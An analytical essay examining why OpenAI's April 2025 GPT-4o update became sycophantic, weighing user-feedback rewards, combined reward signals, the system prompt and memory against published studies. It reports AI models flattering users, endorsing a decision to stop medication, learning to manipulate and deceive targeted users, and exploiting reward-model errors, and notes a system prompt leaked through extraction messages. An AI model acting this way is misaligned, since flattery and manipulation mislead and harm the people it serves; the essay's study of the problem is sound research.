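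The public reward models favored correction on most of the prompts, but they may be a poor guide to OpenAI's user-feedback reward, and whether it did the same is unknown. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback produces more sycophantic rewards when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because people favor answers that match their own beliefs. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggesting much the same. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are nearly always judging answers to their own prompts. If the conjecture is right, a reward trained on those clicks would lean further toward agreement than one trained on independent judges' choices.

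### Experiments with user reactions

Before April 2025, researchers had already shown that training on user feedback could teach a model to give harmful answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage people who wanted to use drugs or become violent. When only 2% of users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognize those users and treated everyone else appropriately. The manipulative models often scored no worse on existing sycophancy tests. But the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would.

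Han and colleagues did use real reactions, and their experiment comes close to an add-one test of a user-feedback reward. They collected a million example messages from Meta's chatbot, increased the share with a Love reaction to 10%, and trained a classifier to predict the reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight on predicted Love reactions. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million user prompts.

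| | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with no Love reward | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score, compared with no Love reward | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. Users gave the largest share of extra hearts in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The two versions with the Love reward asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. It had learned to do this from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart.

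This is the best available evidence that a modest weight on user reactions can change a chatbot's personality. The three recipes differ only in that weight, so other components of a bundle cannot explain the result. But Han and colleagues compared only one model at each weight, so some of the differences could be noise between training runs. They also did not measure whether the models validated bad ideas or false beliefs, and a chatbot can be bubbly without being sycophantic. Users may also mean something different by a heart than by a thumbs-up.

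Another group at Meta examined thumbs-up clicks and decided against training on them directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The group wanted to increase engagement, and their main reward came from a preference model trained on paid annotators' choices between answers. They also built "user signal models", most of them classifiers of the kind described above, to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment about the answer.

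The twelfth version, V12, failed, and the reward model had badly overestimated how much people would like it. Nie and colleagues routinely checked how often their reward model scored a new version's answers higher than the old version's. On prompts from ordinary users, successful versions usually won 50 to 65% of these comparisons, and V12 won 70.7%. On prompts from Meta's internal testing, V12 won only 43.7%. In a weeklong A/B test, their measure of how regularly people used the characters hardly changed (+0.05%), and their measure of how much people used them fell by 2.9%.

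Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in a reward model fitted too closely to user traffic. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. In this case, a high reward score did not translate into satisfied users, but the parallel with the April update is imperfect. They do not attribute the failure to thumbs-up clicks in particular, and V12 disappointed users in its A/B test, whereas OpenAI's testers liked HH.

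The more relevant findings concern the user signal models themselves. In a small study, the predictors of continued conversation and of thumbs-up clicks largely agreed with the preference model about which versions were better, so the clicks did contain useful information. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that reinforcement learning could exploit:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and then rewarded the final answer, so the predictor favored long answers over questions.
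- Users often clicked at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the predictor favored flattering goodbyes.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor could do well by recognizing the type of conversation without judging the answer.
- The predictor gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier messages and too little to the quality of the latest answer.

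Nie and colleagues say that the bias toward goodbyes reproduces the ChatGPT problem, citing OpenAI's explanation. The comparison is a stretch, because wishing someone a good night is very different from praising their decision to stop taking medication, and Nie and colleagues do not report that their models gave that kind of praise. But the finding matches the goodbyes in Han and colleagues' experiment, and it shows that thumbs-up clicks can reward pleasantries for reasons unrelated to the quality of an answer.

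Because of these biases and the failure of V12, Meta used the signals only to rank answers. In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to a prompt, scoring models rank them, and the developers keep the best one as a training example if it scores highly enough. User signals therefore influence what the model learns only by helping to choose among existing answers. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new answers in response to the score, which gives it many more opportunities to learn answers that the predictor scores too highly. According to OpenAI, the April update used the thumbs data in a reward signal, a use that Nie and colleagues came to consider unsuitable.

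Their experiments also suggest that not every change in style comes from the reward. Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from answers before the reward model scored them, so using emoji could not raise the model's score. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They attribute the rise to the earlier conversations in the training prompts, whose style the model imitated and amplified. If OpenAI trained on conversations with an already flattering version of ChatGPT, flattery could have increased in the same way, but OpenAI has not described its training prompts.

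### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

The argument that the thumbs-up reward caused the sycophancy assumes that people approve of sycophantic answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an influential early source for this idea, describes sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. According to Shapira and colleagues, its main finding was that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

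Newer evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker and less consistent than many accounts of sycophancy assume. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how strongly answers agreed with users in three collections of human choices. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF (unrelated to OpenAI's HH), crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on an open website, and in Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose between answers.

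The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The last column shows this gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreeing would usually be wrong.

| Dataset | More agreeable preferred | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable preferred | Gap (points) | Gap on invalid moral claims |
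|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference was for warranted agreement. On valid factual claims, for example, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. They add that training on many such examples could still teach a model to associate agreement with reward, which might lead it to agree with people who are wrong.

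This is a serious objection to the view that all human feedback produces sycophancy, but a weaker one to the claim about ChatGPT's thumbs, because paired choices differ from clicks. Someone comparing two answers can see a candid alternative next to the flattering one, while a ChatGPT user normally sees a single answer and may not notice what it left out. ChatGPT users also choose whether to rate anything, whereas annotators judge the pairs they are given. And a hired annotator has less reason to be pleased by praise for a business plan than the person who wrote it.

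Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three datasets to ChatGPT, since its voters are real users who choose the answer they like. It also has by far the largest gap on invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts, but can't confirm it, because the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and annotators.

A modest preference in the data can also produce a large change in behavior. Excluding ties, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer 28.4 times for every 19.8 times they preferred the less agreeable one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that ratio corresponds to a difference in reward of log(28.4/19.8), or about 0.36. In the earlier example, where the model endorses a false claim 10% of the time, this difference raises the rate to 14% at β = 1 and to 40% at β = 5. The calculation is crude because it sorts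 all answers into two kinds and uses invented values of β. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed people's choices but did not train a model on them, so their results do not rule out a large effect from training.

In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models with an AI judge in place of human feedback. From a list of 3,602 values, they chose 20, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because they seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. For each value, another AI model wrote one grading rubric that emphasized it and one that favored its opposite. The instructions to that model did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views. The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each rubric.

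After 1,000 steps, models trained with the emphasized values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for their counterparts. The difference had grown from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 2.95, and was positive for all 20 values by the end. A model trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of cases, so emphasizing a value added about two points. With 20 values chosen at random, some differences were positive and others negative.

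This experiment supports the general mechanism, since only the reward differed within each pair and its effect grew with training. But the effect is small, even though Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the values to produce it, and they found a larger one from giving models personal information about the user. The experiment also makes it harder to single out thumbs-up clicks as the cause, because a reward for being supportive can increase sycophancy without any data from users. OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's default personality in the same update and didn't disclose which rewards it used to do so.

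## Did several changes tip the balance together?

If a reward for being supportive can make a model more sycophantic without any user data, the April bundle may have contained more than one source of sycophancy. On May 2, OpenAI likewise described the user-feedback reward as one of several changes that "had looked beneficial individually" but may together have made the model sycophantic by weakening the primary reward signal.

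OpenAI called this an "early assessment" when it published it four days after the rollback began, and said it was still working to understand what had gone wrong. Three days earlier, on Tuesday, it had given a narrower account that blamed short-term feedback. Further investigation may have turned up other causes. But a company under criticism also has some reason to prefer an explanation in which each change passed its tests and the problem came only from combining them. OpenAI did not say why it had broadened its account.

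The account combines the claim that the new reward favored agreeable answers with the claim that the changes reduced the primary reward signal's influence on the finished model. A new signal could reduce that influence even if it had nothing to do with flattery, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

### When the total reward favors sycophancy

As in the earlier business-plan example, suppose that the total reward is a weighted sum of the separate signals:

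*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is an answer's score on signal *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that signal's weight. Now give each answer a sycophancy score *s*, from 0 for a candid answer to 1 for a fully sycophantic one. Let *b*ᵢ be the slope of signal *i*, meaning how many points its score rises, on average, as *s* goes from 0 to 1. A signal that penalizes sycophancy has a negative slope. The slope of the total reward is then

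*B* = Σ *w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ

A small amount of training multiplies each answer's probability by roughly 1 + β(*R* − mean *R*), where β is again how hard training pushes toward high rewards. Putting this factor into the Price equation gives the change in average sycophancy:

Δ*T* ≈ β × Cov(*R*, *s*) = β × Var(*s*) × *B*

The variance, Var(*s*), measures how much the model's answers differ in sycophancy. Neither β nor the variance can be negative, so training favors sycophancy when *B* is positive and discourages it when *B* is negative.

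A signal can push a model toward sycophancy even if nobody designed it to. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, the reward depended only on a hidden quality score. A trait that didn't affect the score still rose when it was more common among good answers than bad ones, and fell when it was more common among bad ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every signal has a weight of 1. The old version has a primary signal that penalizes sycophancy and a preference signal, trained on people's choices between answers, that slightly rewards it. The company considers adding a feedback signal and retraining the preference signal on newer data.

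| Version | Primary slope | Preference slope | Feedback slope | Total (*B*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | −1.0 | +0.6 | – | −0.4 |
| Feedback signal added | −1.0 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Newer data | −1.0 | +0.9 | – | −0.1 |
| Both changes | −1.0 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

With either change alone, training still discourages sycophancy. With both, it favors sycophancy, even though the primary signal has not changed at all.

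Newer data could plausibly change a slope this much. The datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed differed widely in how much people preferred agreement with invalid moral claims, so a preference signal depends heavily on whose choices it is trained on. But OpenAI has not said what its "fresher data" was. If it was mainly text about recent events, it may not have changed the slope of any reward.

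The example also shows that OpenAI's joint explanation and the simpler one, which blames the user-feedback reward, can describe the same training process with slightly different numbers. The old version's total is 0.4 below zero. A feedback signal with a slope of 0.3 cannot close that gap alone, but it could with a slope of 0.5, or with a slope of 0.3 and twice the weight. OpenAI has not published the actual values.

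The answer may also depend on the prompt. Suppose half the prompts concern facts, where the primary signal easily detects false claims and has a slope of −1.3, and half concern users' creative work, where its slope is only −0.7. The average is still −1.0. Adding only the feedback signal gives a total slope of −0.4 on factual prompts and +0.2 on creative ones. The average stays below zero, but training still pushes the model toward praising a user's bad poem. An investigator who tested only factual questions would conclude that the feedback signal was not enough by itself.

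### What dilution can do by itself

In the example, adding the feedback signal cuts the primary signal's share of the total weight from a half to a third. This is the plainest meaning of a weakened influence, but a smaller share does not always change the effect of training. If the company adds a signal with a weight of 1 and a slope of zero, *B* stays at −0.4, and a small amount of training reduces sycophancy as much as before.

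The share matters if the company keeps the total weight constant, because each new signal then takes weight from the others. Some training methods do something similar automatically. Soubki and colleagues used one that divides rewards by how much they vary among answers to the same prompt, so a new signal that makes rewards vary more shrinks the effect of the existing signals. For the same reason, a signal whose scores vary widely can dominate one with the same nominal weight whose scores barely vary.

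To see how much dilution might matter, suppose the model gives sycophantic answers 20% of the time before reinforcement learning, and every sycophantic answer scores *B* points higher than every candid one. Training then multiplies the odds of a sycophantic answer by exp(β*B*). With two signals weighted at one half each, *B* is −0.2, and training with β = 10 lowers the rate to 3.3%. Adding a neutral third signal and weighting each at one third changes *B* to −0.13, and the same training lowers the rate only to 6.2%.

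The new version is nearly twice as sycophantic as the old one, although training still reduces sycophancy and no signal has started to favor flattery. This increase matters because users compared the April model with its predecessor, not with the model before reinforcement learning. OpenAI says each update involves new post-training. If that training starts from a fairly sycophantic model, a weaker correction is enough to make the new release more sycophantic than the last.

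Reducing the weight of the primary signal alone can raise the rate above its starting point, but diluting every signal equally cannot, because shrinking a negative total never makes it positive. If the company cuts the primary signal's weight from 1 to 0.5 and leaves the old preference signal's weight at 1, *B* becomes −0.5 + 0.6 = +0.1. Training then favors sycophancy because the old preference signal outweighs the weakened primary signal.

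Meta's experiment with Love reactions offers some evidence that a new reward can weaken an existing one. The average helpfulness score fell as Han and colleagues raised the weight on predicted Love reactions, even though helpfulness was still one of the rewards. This supports OpenAI's claim about dilution more directly than its claim that several changes acted together, because Han and colleagues changed only one component. But the drop in helpfulness may have had little to do with flattery.

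### Why small changes can have a sudden effect

Each change in the invented example raises the reward for *B* by 0.3, whether or not the other is present. Their combined effect on behavior, however, is not simply the sum of their separate effects. The next table uses the original weights of 1, the same starting rate of 20% and three strengths of training.

| Version | *B* | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
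|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | −0.4 | 14% | 3.3% | less than 0.1% |
| Feedback signal added | −0.1 | 18% | 13% | 3.3% |
| Newer data | −0.1 | 18% | 13% | 3.3% |
| Both changes | +0.2 | 23% | 40% | 93% |

With light training, each change alone adds about 4 percentage points and the two together add about 9, so they barely interact. With strong training (β = 20), each change alone adds about 3 points, but together they add 93. A developer looking at the behavior would find a huge interaction, although the reward contains none, because strong training exaggerates small differences in reward. Sycophancy falls almost to zero when *B* is slightly negative and becomes nearly universal when *B* is slightly positive.

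This makes OpenAI's account easier to believe. If the old version was fairly close to the balance point and training was strong, the separate effects of the feedback reward and the newer data, added together, would be enough to tip the balance without any complicated interaction between them.

The arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues had a similar threshold. The habit of following wrong suggestions went from almost absent to nearly total as the accuracy of the suggestions in training rose from 25% to 50%. Their example question had four options, so a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. The experiment shows that a threshold can exist, but it varied only the accuracy of the suggestions, so it doesn't show that several components can cross a threshold together.

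The slopes may also change as the model learns. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked features inside a model over 20 steps of training on arithmetic word problems. Features that correlated with reward at the start generally grew but leveled off after three to five steps, while the model's accuracy continued to improve. Soubki and colleagues describe the Price equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened, not to forecast the rest of a training run. Calculating *B* before training would therefore not have settled how OpenAI's April model would turn out.

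### What "beneficial individually" can mean

OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial, but it had no launch test for sycophancy, so a single change could have been harmful on its own. In the invented example at β = 5, adding only the feedback signal raises the rate of sycophantic answers from 3.3% to 13%. A developer who checks only other measures would not notice the increase.

A stronger reason for doubt is that the complete bundle also generally did well on OpenAI's tests, including those of behavior. If those tests could not detect the whole bundle's sycophancy, a good result for one component on similar tests is almost no evidence of how much that component contributed.

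A good test result could even be a sign that a change contributed to the sycophancy. If OpenAI judged changes partly by how much users liked the answers, a change that made the model slightly more flattering might have scored better as a result. OpenAI has not said which measures it used for individual changes, so this is only a possibility.

OpenAI may have had better measures available. It wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, though this research was not yet part of its launch process. It did not report applying any of this research to the update's separate components, before or after the rollback.

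The May 2 explanation also doesn't describe an experiment showing that the components interacted. For comparison, *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) measured interactions in AI agents that search the web for answers. Selvendran divided the work into four roles, such as writing search queries and extracting the final answer, and assigned each role to the model from before or after reinforcement learning. Tests of all 16 combinations showed that the gains of smaller base models came partly from reasoning and search decisions working together. This required no retraining, because either model could take over a role while the agent was running. Investigators can't swap the effects of individual reward signals this way, because the signals all adjust the same network during training. Without similar comparisons for the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's account remains a plausible hypothesis from people who had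 far more information than they published.

### How a habit spreads from one subject to another

A slightly positive *B* might be enough to produce a model that praised business plans, outlines and decisions to stop taking medication if a habit learned in one setting carries over to others. The essay *Physics of RL* explores this with a simple mathematical model of a different habit, reasoning about how to obtain reward. In each training environment, the AI can do well by learning skills specific to that environment or by using the general habit. Practicing the habit in one environment also strengthens it in similar ones.

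As the number of environments grows, more of them therefore support the habit. In the simulations, even an initially very rare habit could dominate if training was varied enough. The habit had to earn more reward on average than the specific skills and carry over at least as well. The essay warns against taking the details seriously until someone tests the model's assumptions with real language models.

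Flattery resembles the general habit in some ways. The same compliment suits a poem and a business plan, although criticizing each well takes different knowledge. Suppose that rewarding praise on one kind of prompt also increases praise on each of 20 other kinds by a tenth as much. Rewarding praise on all 21 kinds would then triple the increase on each, because each kind gets its own full effect plus 20 × 0.1 from the others.

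Good habits can also spread. In separate research, OpenAI trained a model with a small amount of data meant to reward traits such as honesty and openness to correction, in fields ranging from health to law, and found evidence that such training can improve a model's behavior more broadly. Training with a primary reward signal that favors candor may have the same effect. If so, the outcome in April would have depended partly on whether praise or candor spread more easily. Spreading would magnify a push toward flattery whether the push came from one component or several, so it does not favor OpenAI's joint explanation over the simpler one.

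Arguments about such training pressures have mostly been qualitative. OpenAI, for example, wrote that the changes had weakened its primary signal but did not say by how much. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring these pressures. It is meant to identify which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers report testing it on several training setups. Such measurements could let others check OpenAI's claim about the primary signal.

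If the joint account is right, OpenAI also had alternatives to dropping a component. In the invented example, raising the primary signal's weight from 1 to 1.6 brings *B* back to −0.4 with both changes still in place. Soubki and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, subtracting a penalty, λ*s*, from the reward of any answer that shows the unwanted trait. In the example, λ = 0.6 would also bring *B* back to −0.4. But a penalty requires an automatic score for sycophancy, and a crude score could teach the model to contradict users who are right.

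## Did memory or the system prompt cause it?

The explanations so far concern how OpenAI trained the model. But ChatGPT also adds the system prompt and, often, stored information from memory to the user's message, and this text affects its answers.

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. The system prompt and memory leave the weights alone and change the text the model responds to. Let *S*(*m*, *c*) be the rate of sycophantic answers from model *m* with surrounding text *c*, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the surrounding text before and after the April launch. The jump from the old version, GG, to the new one, HH, is then

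*S*(HH, *c*₂) − *S*(GG, *c*₁) = [*S*(HH, *c*₁) − *S*(GG, *c*₁)] + [*S*(HH, *c*₂) − *S*(HH, *c*₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new weights, and the second is the effect of any change in the text. If the text stayed the same, the second bracket is zero, even if the text strongly affects the answers. Anyone who blames the prompt or memory therefore has to identify a change in the text that week or explain why the new model responded more strongly to the same text.

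### The prompt that took the blame

Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, first blamed the system prompt. After the company's initial fix, McLaughlin wrote on X that OpenAI had launched the update with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote.

Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, presented the earlier system prompt as the cause of the sycophancy. Willison compared copies from before and after the fix, which an X user known as elder_plinius had obtained with messages that trick a model into repeating its hidden instructions. The earlier prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI replaced these with instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

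Willison later corrected this conclusion. OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase was not the cause, other observers reported that it was much older than the update, and the new prompt was only a temporary workaround. In its longer explanation, OpenAI also mentioned the prompt change only as a way to reduce the harm quickly, and did not explain what McLaughlin had meant.

The two leaked prompts came from before and after the fix, but an investigator looking for the cause of the jump in sycophancy would need the prompts from before and after the launch. If both of those contained "match the user's vibe", the launch did not introduce that phrase.

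It is also a mistake to infer that the old prompt caused the behavior because a new prompt reduced it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the models give these percentages of sycophantic answers:

| Model | "Match the vibe" prompt | "Avoid flattery" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GG (old) | 10 | 5 |
| HH (new) | 40 | 20 |

GG gives sycophantic answers only 10% of the time with the old prompt, so the rise to 40% comes entirely from the new model. Replacing the old prompt halves the rate in the bottom row, but that doesn't show the prompt caused the rise, because an instruction not to flatter can suppress flattery whatever its cause.

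OpenAI's prompt fix removed the line about the user's vibe and added a ban on flattery at the same time, so the ban could account for all of the improvement.

The phrase could still be part of the cause, even though it predates the update and did not change. Suppose that deleting the phrase without replacing it would lower the rate from 10% to 9% with GG but from 40% to 25% with HH. The phrase would then add one percentage point to the old model's rate and 15 to the new model's. This interaction could arise if the new training had made the model more inclined to treat "match the user's vibe" as a reason to go along with a delusion.

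Another line of the prompt might have changed at launch, which would fit McLaughlin's remark better. The reports about the phrase's age don't rule this out, and OpenAI did not publish its system prompts at the time. Willison wished the company would publish them, as Anthropic did, so that people would not have to rely on leaks.

OpenAI's actions suggest that the system prompt was not the whole cause. The company said its new prompt had reduced much of the negative impact, yet it began replacing the model the next day. If a bad prompt had been the only problem, OpenAI could have corrected it and kept the new model. The update had also changed the model's weights, as Lambert stressed. But OpenAI may simply have been cautious, and it published no measurements of the prompt change's effect.

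### How much the product changes the model

Even a few lines of instructions may matter, because the same model can behave very differently inside and outside ChatGPT. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's API, which lets developers send text to a model without using the chat product.

The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another AI model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. Two research assistants graded each answer for harmful behaviors, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and for helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

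GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in ChatGPT. It referred users to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. For GPT-5, the differences were smaller and reversed, with somewhat more harmful behavior in ChatGPT.

The product around a model can greatly affect its behavior. But ChatGPT seems to have restrained GPT-4o, which behaved worse without it. If ChatGPT's instructions had made a well-behaved model sycophantic, we would expect the model to behave better without them.

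The comparison is weak evidence about April. Kirgis and colleagues tested a later version of GPT-4o, with only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface. They assumed from OpenAI's documentation that the weights were the same in both interfaces. ChatGPT may also have routed some sensitive conversations to a different model. Their GPT-5 results show how risky it is to rely on a model's name. Through the API, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behavior in August 2025, but the balance had reversed by October.

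The tests used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, so they could not measure the effect of memory. GPT-4o still showed three times as much harmful behavior in these chats as GPT-5 did. At least in its later version, GPT-4o could be sycophantic without stored information about the user.

### OpenAI's position on memory

OpenAI was more willing to say that memory had contributed to the April episode. It wrote on May 2 that it had seen memory make the effects of sycophancy worse "in some cases", but had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. It did not say how many cases it had seen or whether it had compared answers with memory on and off. The lack of evidence could mean that OpenAI had looked for a broad effect and found none, or that it had not yet looked.

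Lambert took the statement to mean that memory made sycophancy worse for some users and changed nothing for most. He thought a user's memory probably includes key facts that the model extracts and stores, instructions the user has written, a search through past conversations and perhaps recent thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. He considered these features extremely hard to test, because a company would need invented users who cover the whole range of normal use.

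In the same post, OpenAI also listed memory among the changes in the April update, but didn't say how that change related to the cases it had seen. According to the OpenAI release notes, the update improved when GPT-4o saves memories. If OpenAI trained the model to do this, the change affected the weights and could have altered answers even for users with no stored memories, which would make it one more component of the training bundle. If the change mainly affected what ChatGPT stored, its effects should have built up as ChatGPT saved new memories. Users were already complaining during the first weekend, so a slow buildup is unlikely to have been the main cause.

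OpenAI had also begun improving ChatGPT's memory earlier in April. Latent Space's *Please stop forcing Clippy on those who want Anton* was first a complaint about that feature, titled "Please don't put memory everywhere", before the flattery became the bigger story. The timing makes memory a plausible cause. But OpenAI's account of the rollback describes restoring an earlier model and does not mention withdrawing the memory feature. If the feature stayed on while the answers became more balanced, it was not enough to cause the behavior by itself.

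### Parakhin and the hidden profiles

Mikhail Parakhin, who had led AI work on Microsoft's Bing and worked closely with OpenAI, connected memory to flattery in a different way. Parakhin wrote on X that when "we" were first shipping memory, the plan was to let users see and edit the profiles the AI had written about them. People reacted badly to remarks such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the team hid the profiles. "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF," Parakhin added. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves* reports that Parakhin had argued with the team about this until they produced Parakhin's own profile, which upset Parakhin.

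Parakhin's account may not be about ChatGPT. The Decoder presents it as the reason ChatGPT began flattering users, and Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, calls it a "shockingly upfront disclosure from an AI insider". But Willison (2025), who posted the part about the profiles, labeled it as a remark about Bing, and Latent Space found it unclear how far Parakhin spoke for OpenAI. If "we" meant the Bing team, Parakhin knew firsthand how users reacted to their profiles but may only have been guessing about OpenAI's training.

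If Parakhin's account is accurate, the flattery came from the model's weights, not from memory or the system prompt. He wrote that a model trained to flatter stays that way and that "turning memory off and on doesn't change the model". In his account, memory gave the company a reason to train for flattery. OpenAI's release notes also mention improvements to memory in September 2024, so users' reactions to the first profiles can't explain why the behavior jumped in late April 2025 unless OpenAI changed its training in response only then.

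Goedecke informally tested o3, another OpenAI model, which had access to memory but supposedly had not had the same flattery training. When asked for honest criticism of Goedecke's personality, o3's response mostly criticized habits in using the chatbot, such as abruptly changing the subject. This was much milder than the wounding profile in Parakhin's story. But it was one person's test, and Goedecke suspected that the criticism would hurt more if the stored conversations were more personal.

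### Experiments with profiles and past conversations

Researchers have since measured how receiving personal information about a user affects a model. Alongside their analysis of human preferences, Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement from a model, each written for one of 953 invented people. The messages cover claims about facts, morals, the user's own abilities and work, and the nature of AI, and use tactics such as flattery, hostility and emotional pressure. Annotations mark each claim as false, contested or impossible to verify, so that an AI grader can distinguish unwarranted agreement from agreement with someone who is right.

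They gave the messages to 14 models, including GPT-4o, under 13 conditions. Some conditions put a one-paragraph profile in the system prompt, some put a long conversation before the message, and others did both. Each conversation was about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The table shows how much the rate of inappropriate agreement changed from the condition with no added text.

| Text added before the user's message | Change (percentage points) |
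|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +7.0 |
| Another person's profile | +0.3 |
| The user's own past conversation | +1.7 |
| Another person's past conversation | +2.2 |
| Long text on mathematics, science and coding | −1.5 |
| The user's profile, then the long technical text | +2.4 |
| The user's profile, then the user's past conversation | +3.5 |

Placing the user's own profile directly before the message produced the largest increase, raising the average rate by 6.97 points, from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose for all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o.

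Length cannot explain the increases, since the long technical text slightly lowered the rate. Another person's profile made almost no difference, which suggests that a profile raises the rate by providing information relevant to the message. But another person's conversation raised the rate slightly more than the user's own. Even a mixture with only about a tenth of its text from the user's conversation raised it by 2.4 points. Personal conversation therefore seems to encourage agreement whether or not it contains accurate information about the user.

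The profile had a much weaker effect when 32,000 tokens separated it from the message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the intervening text may have diluted the profile, or that a personal conversation may have already supplied the same information, but their experiment cannot show which. They also caution that the experiment measures sensitivity to invented profiles, not how often real users encounter the problem. The messages were written to suit the profiles, while the facts ChatGPT stores might be unrelated to the user's question.

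In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students used a chatbot in place of their usual one for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then had five models answer ten personal questions based on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

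Each model answered under three conditions: with no added text, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile that an AI model distilled from that history. The last two columns give the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no added text | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
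| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from. One likely reason is that the prompt containing the profile also included an instruction to personalize the answer. Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Memory and the system prompt may therefore interact, and a line such as "match the user's vibe" could do more harm when the model also has a profile to match. Neither experiment tested that combination with the April model.

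Some of the increase had nothing to do with the students, since unrelated, AI-written conversations about facts and writing tasks also raised the rate, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. This conflicts with the SycoDrift experiment, where technical text produced a small decrease, though the two experiments used different models, texts and questions. The accuracy of a model's guesses about a student's personality made no significant difference.

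Jain and colleagues could not test ChatGPT's memory itself because OpenAI doesn't offer it through the API. They built their profiles with a simple method, and they note that commercial systems may be more sophisticated. All their participants were students.

### What memory could have done in April

Both experiments compare answers with and without personal information, but the question about April is why answers changed from one week to the next. Many users had stored memories before the update, so GG's answers already reflected any effect of those memories. Memory could therefore have a large effect on answers without having contributed to the jump.

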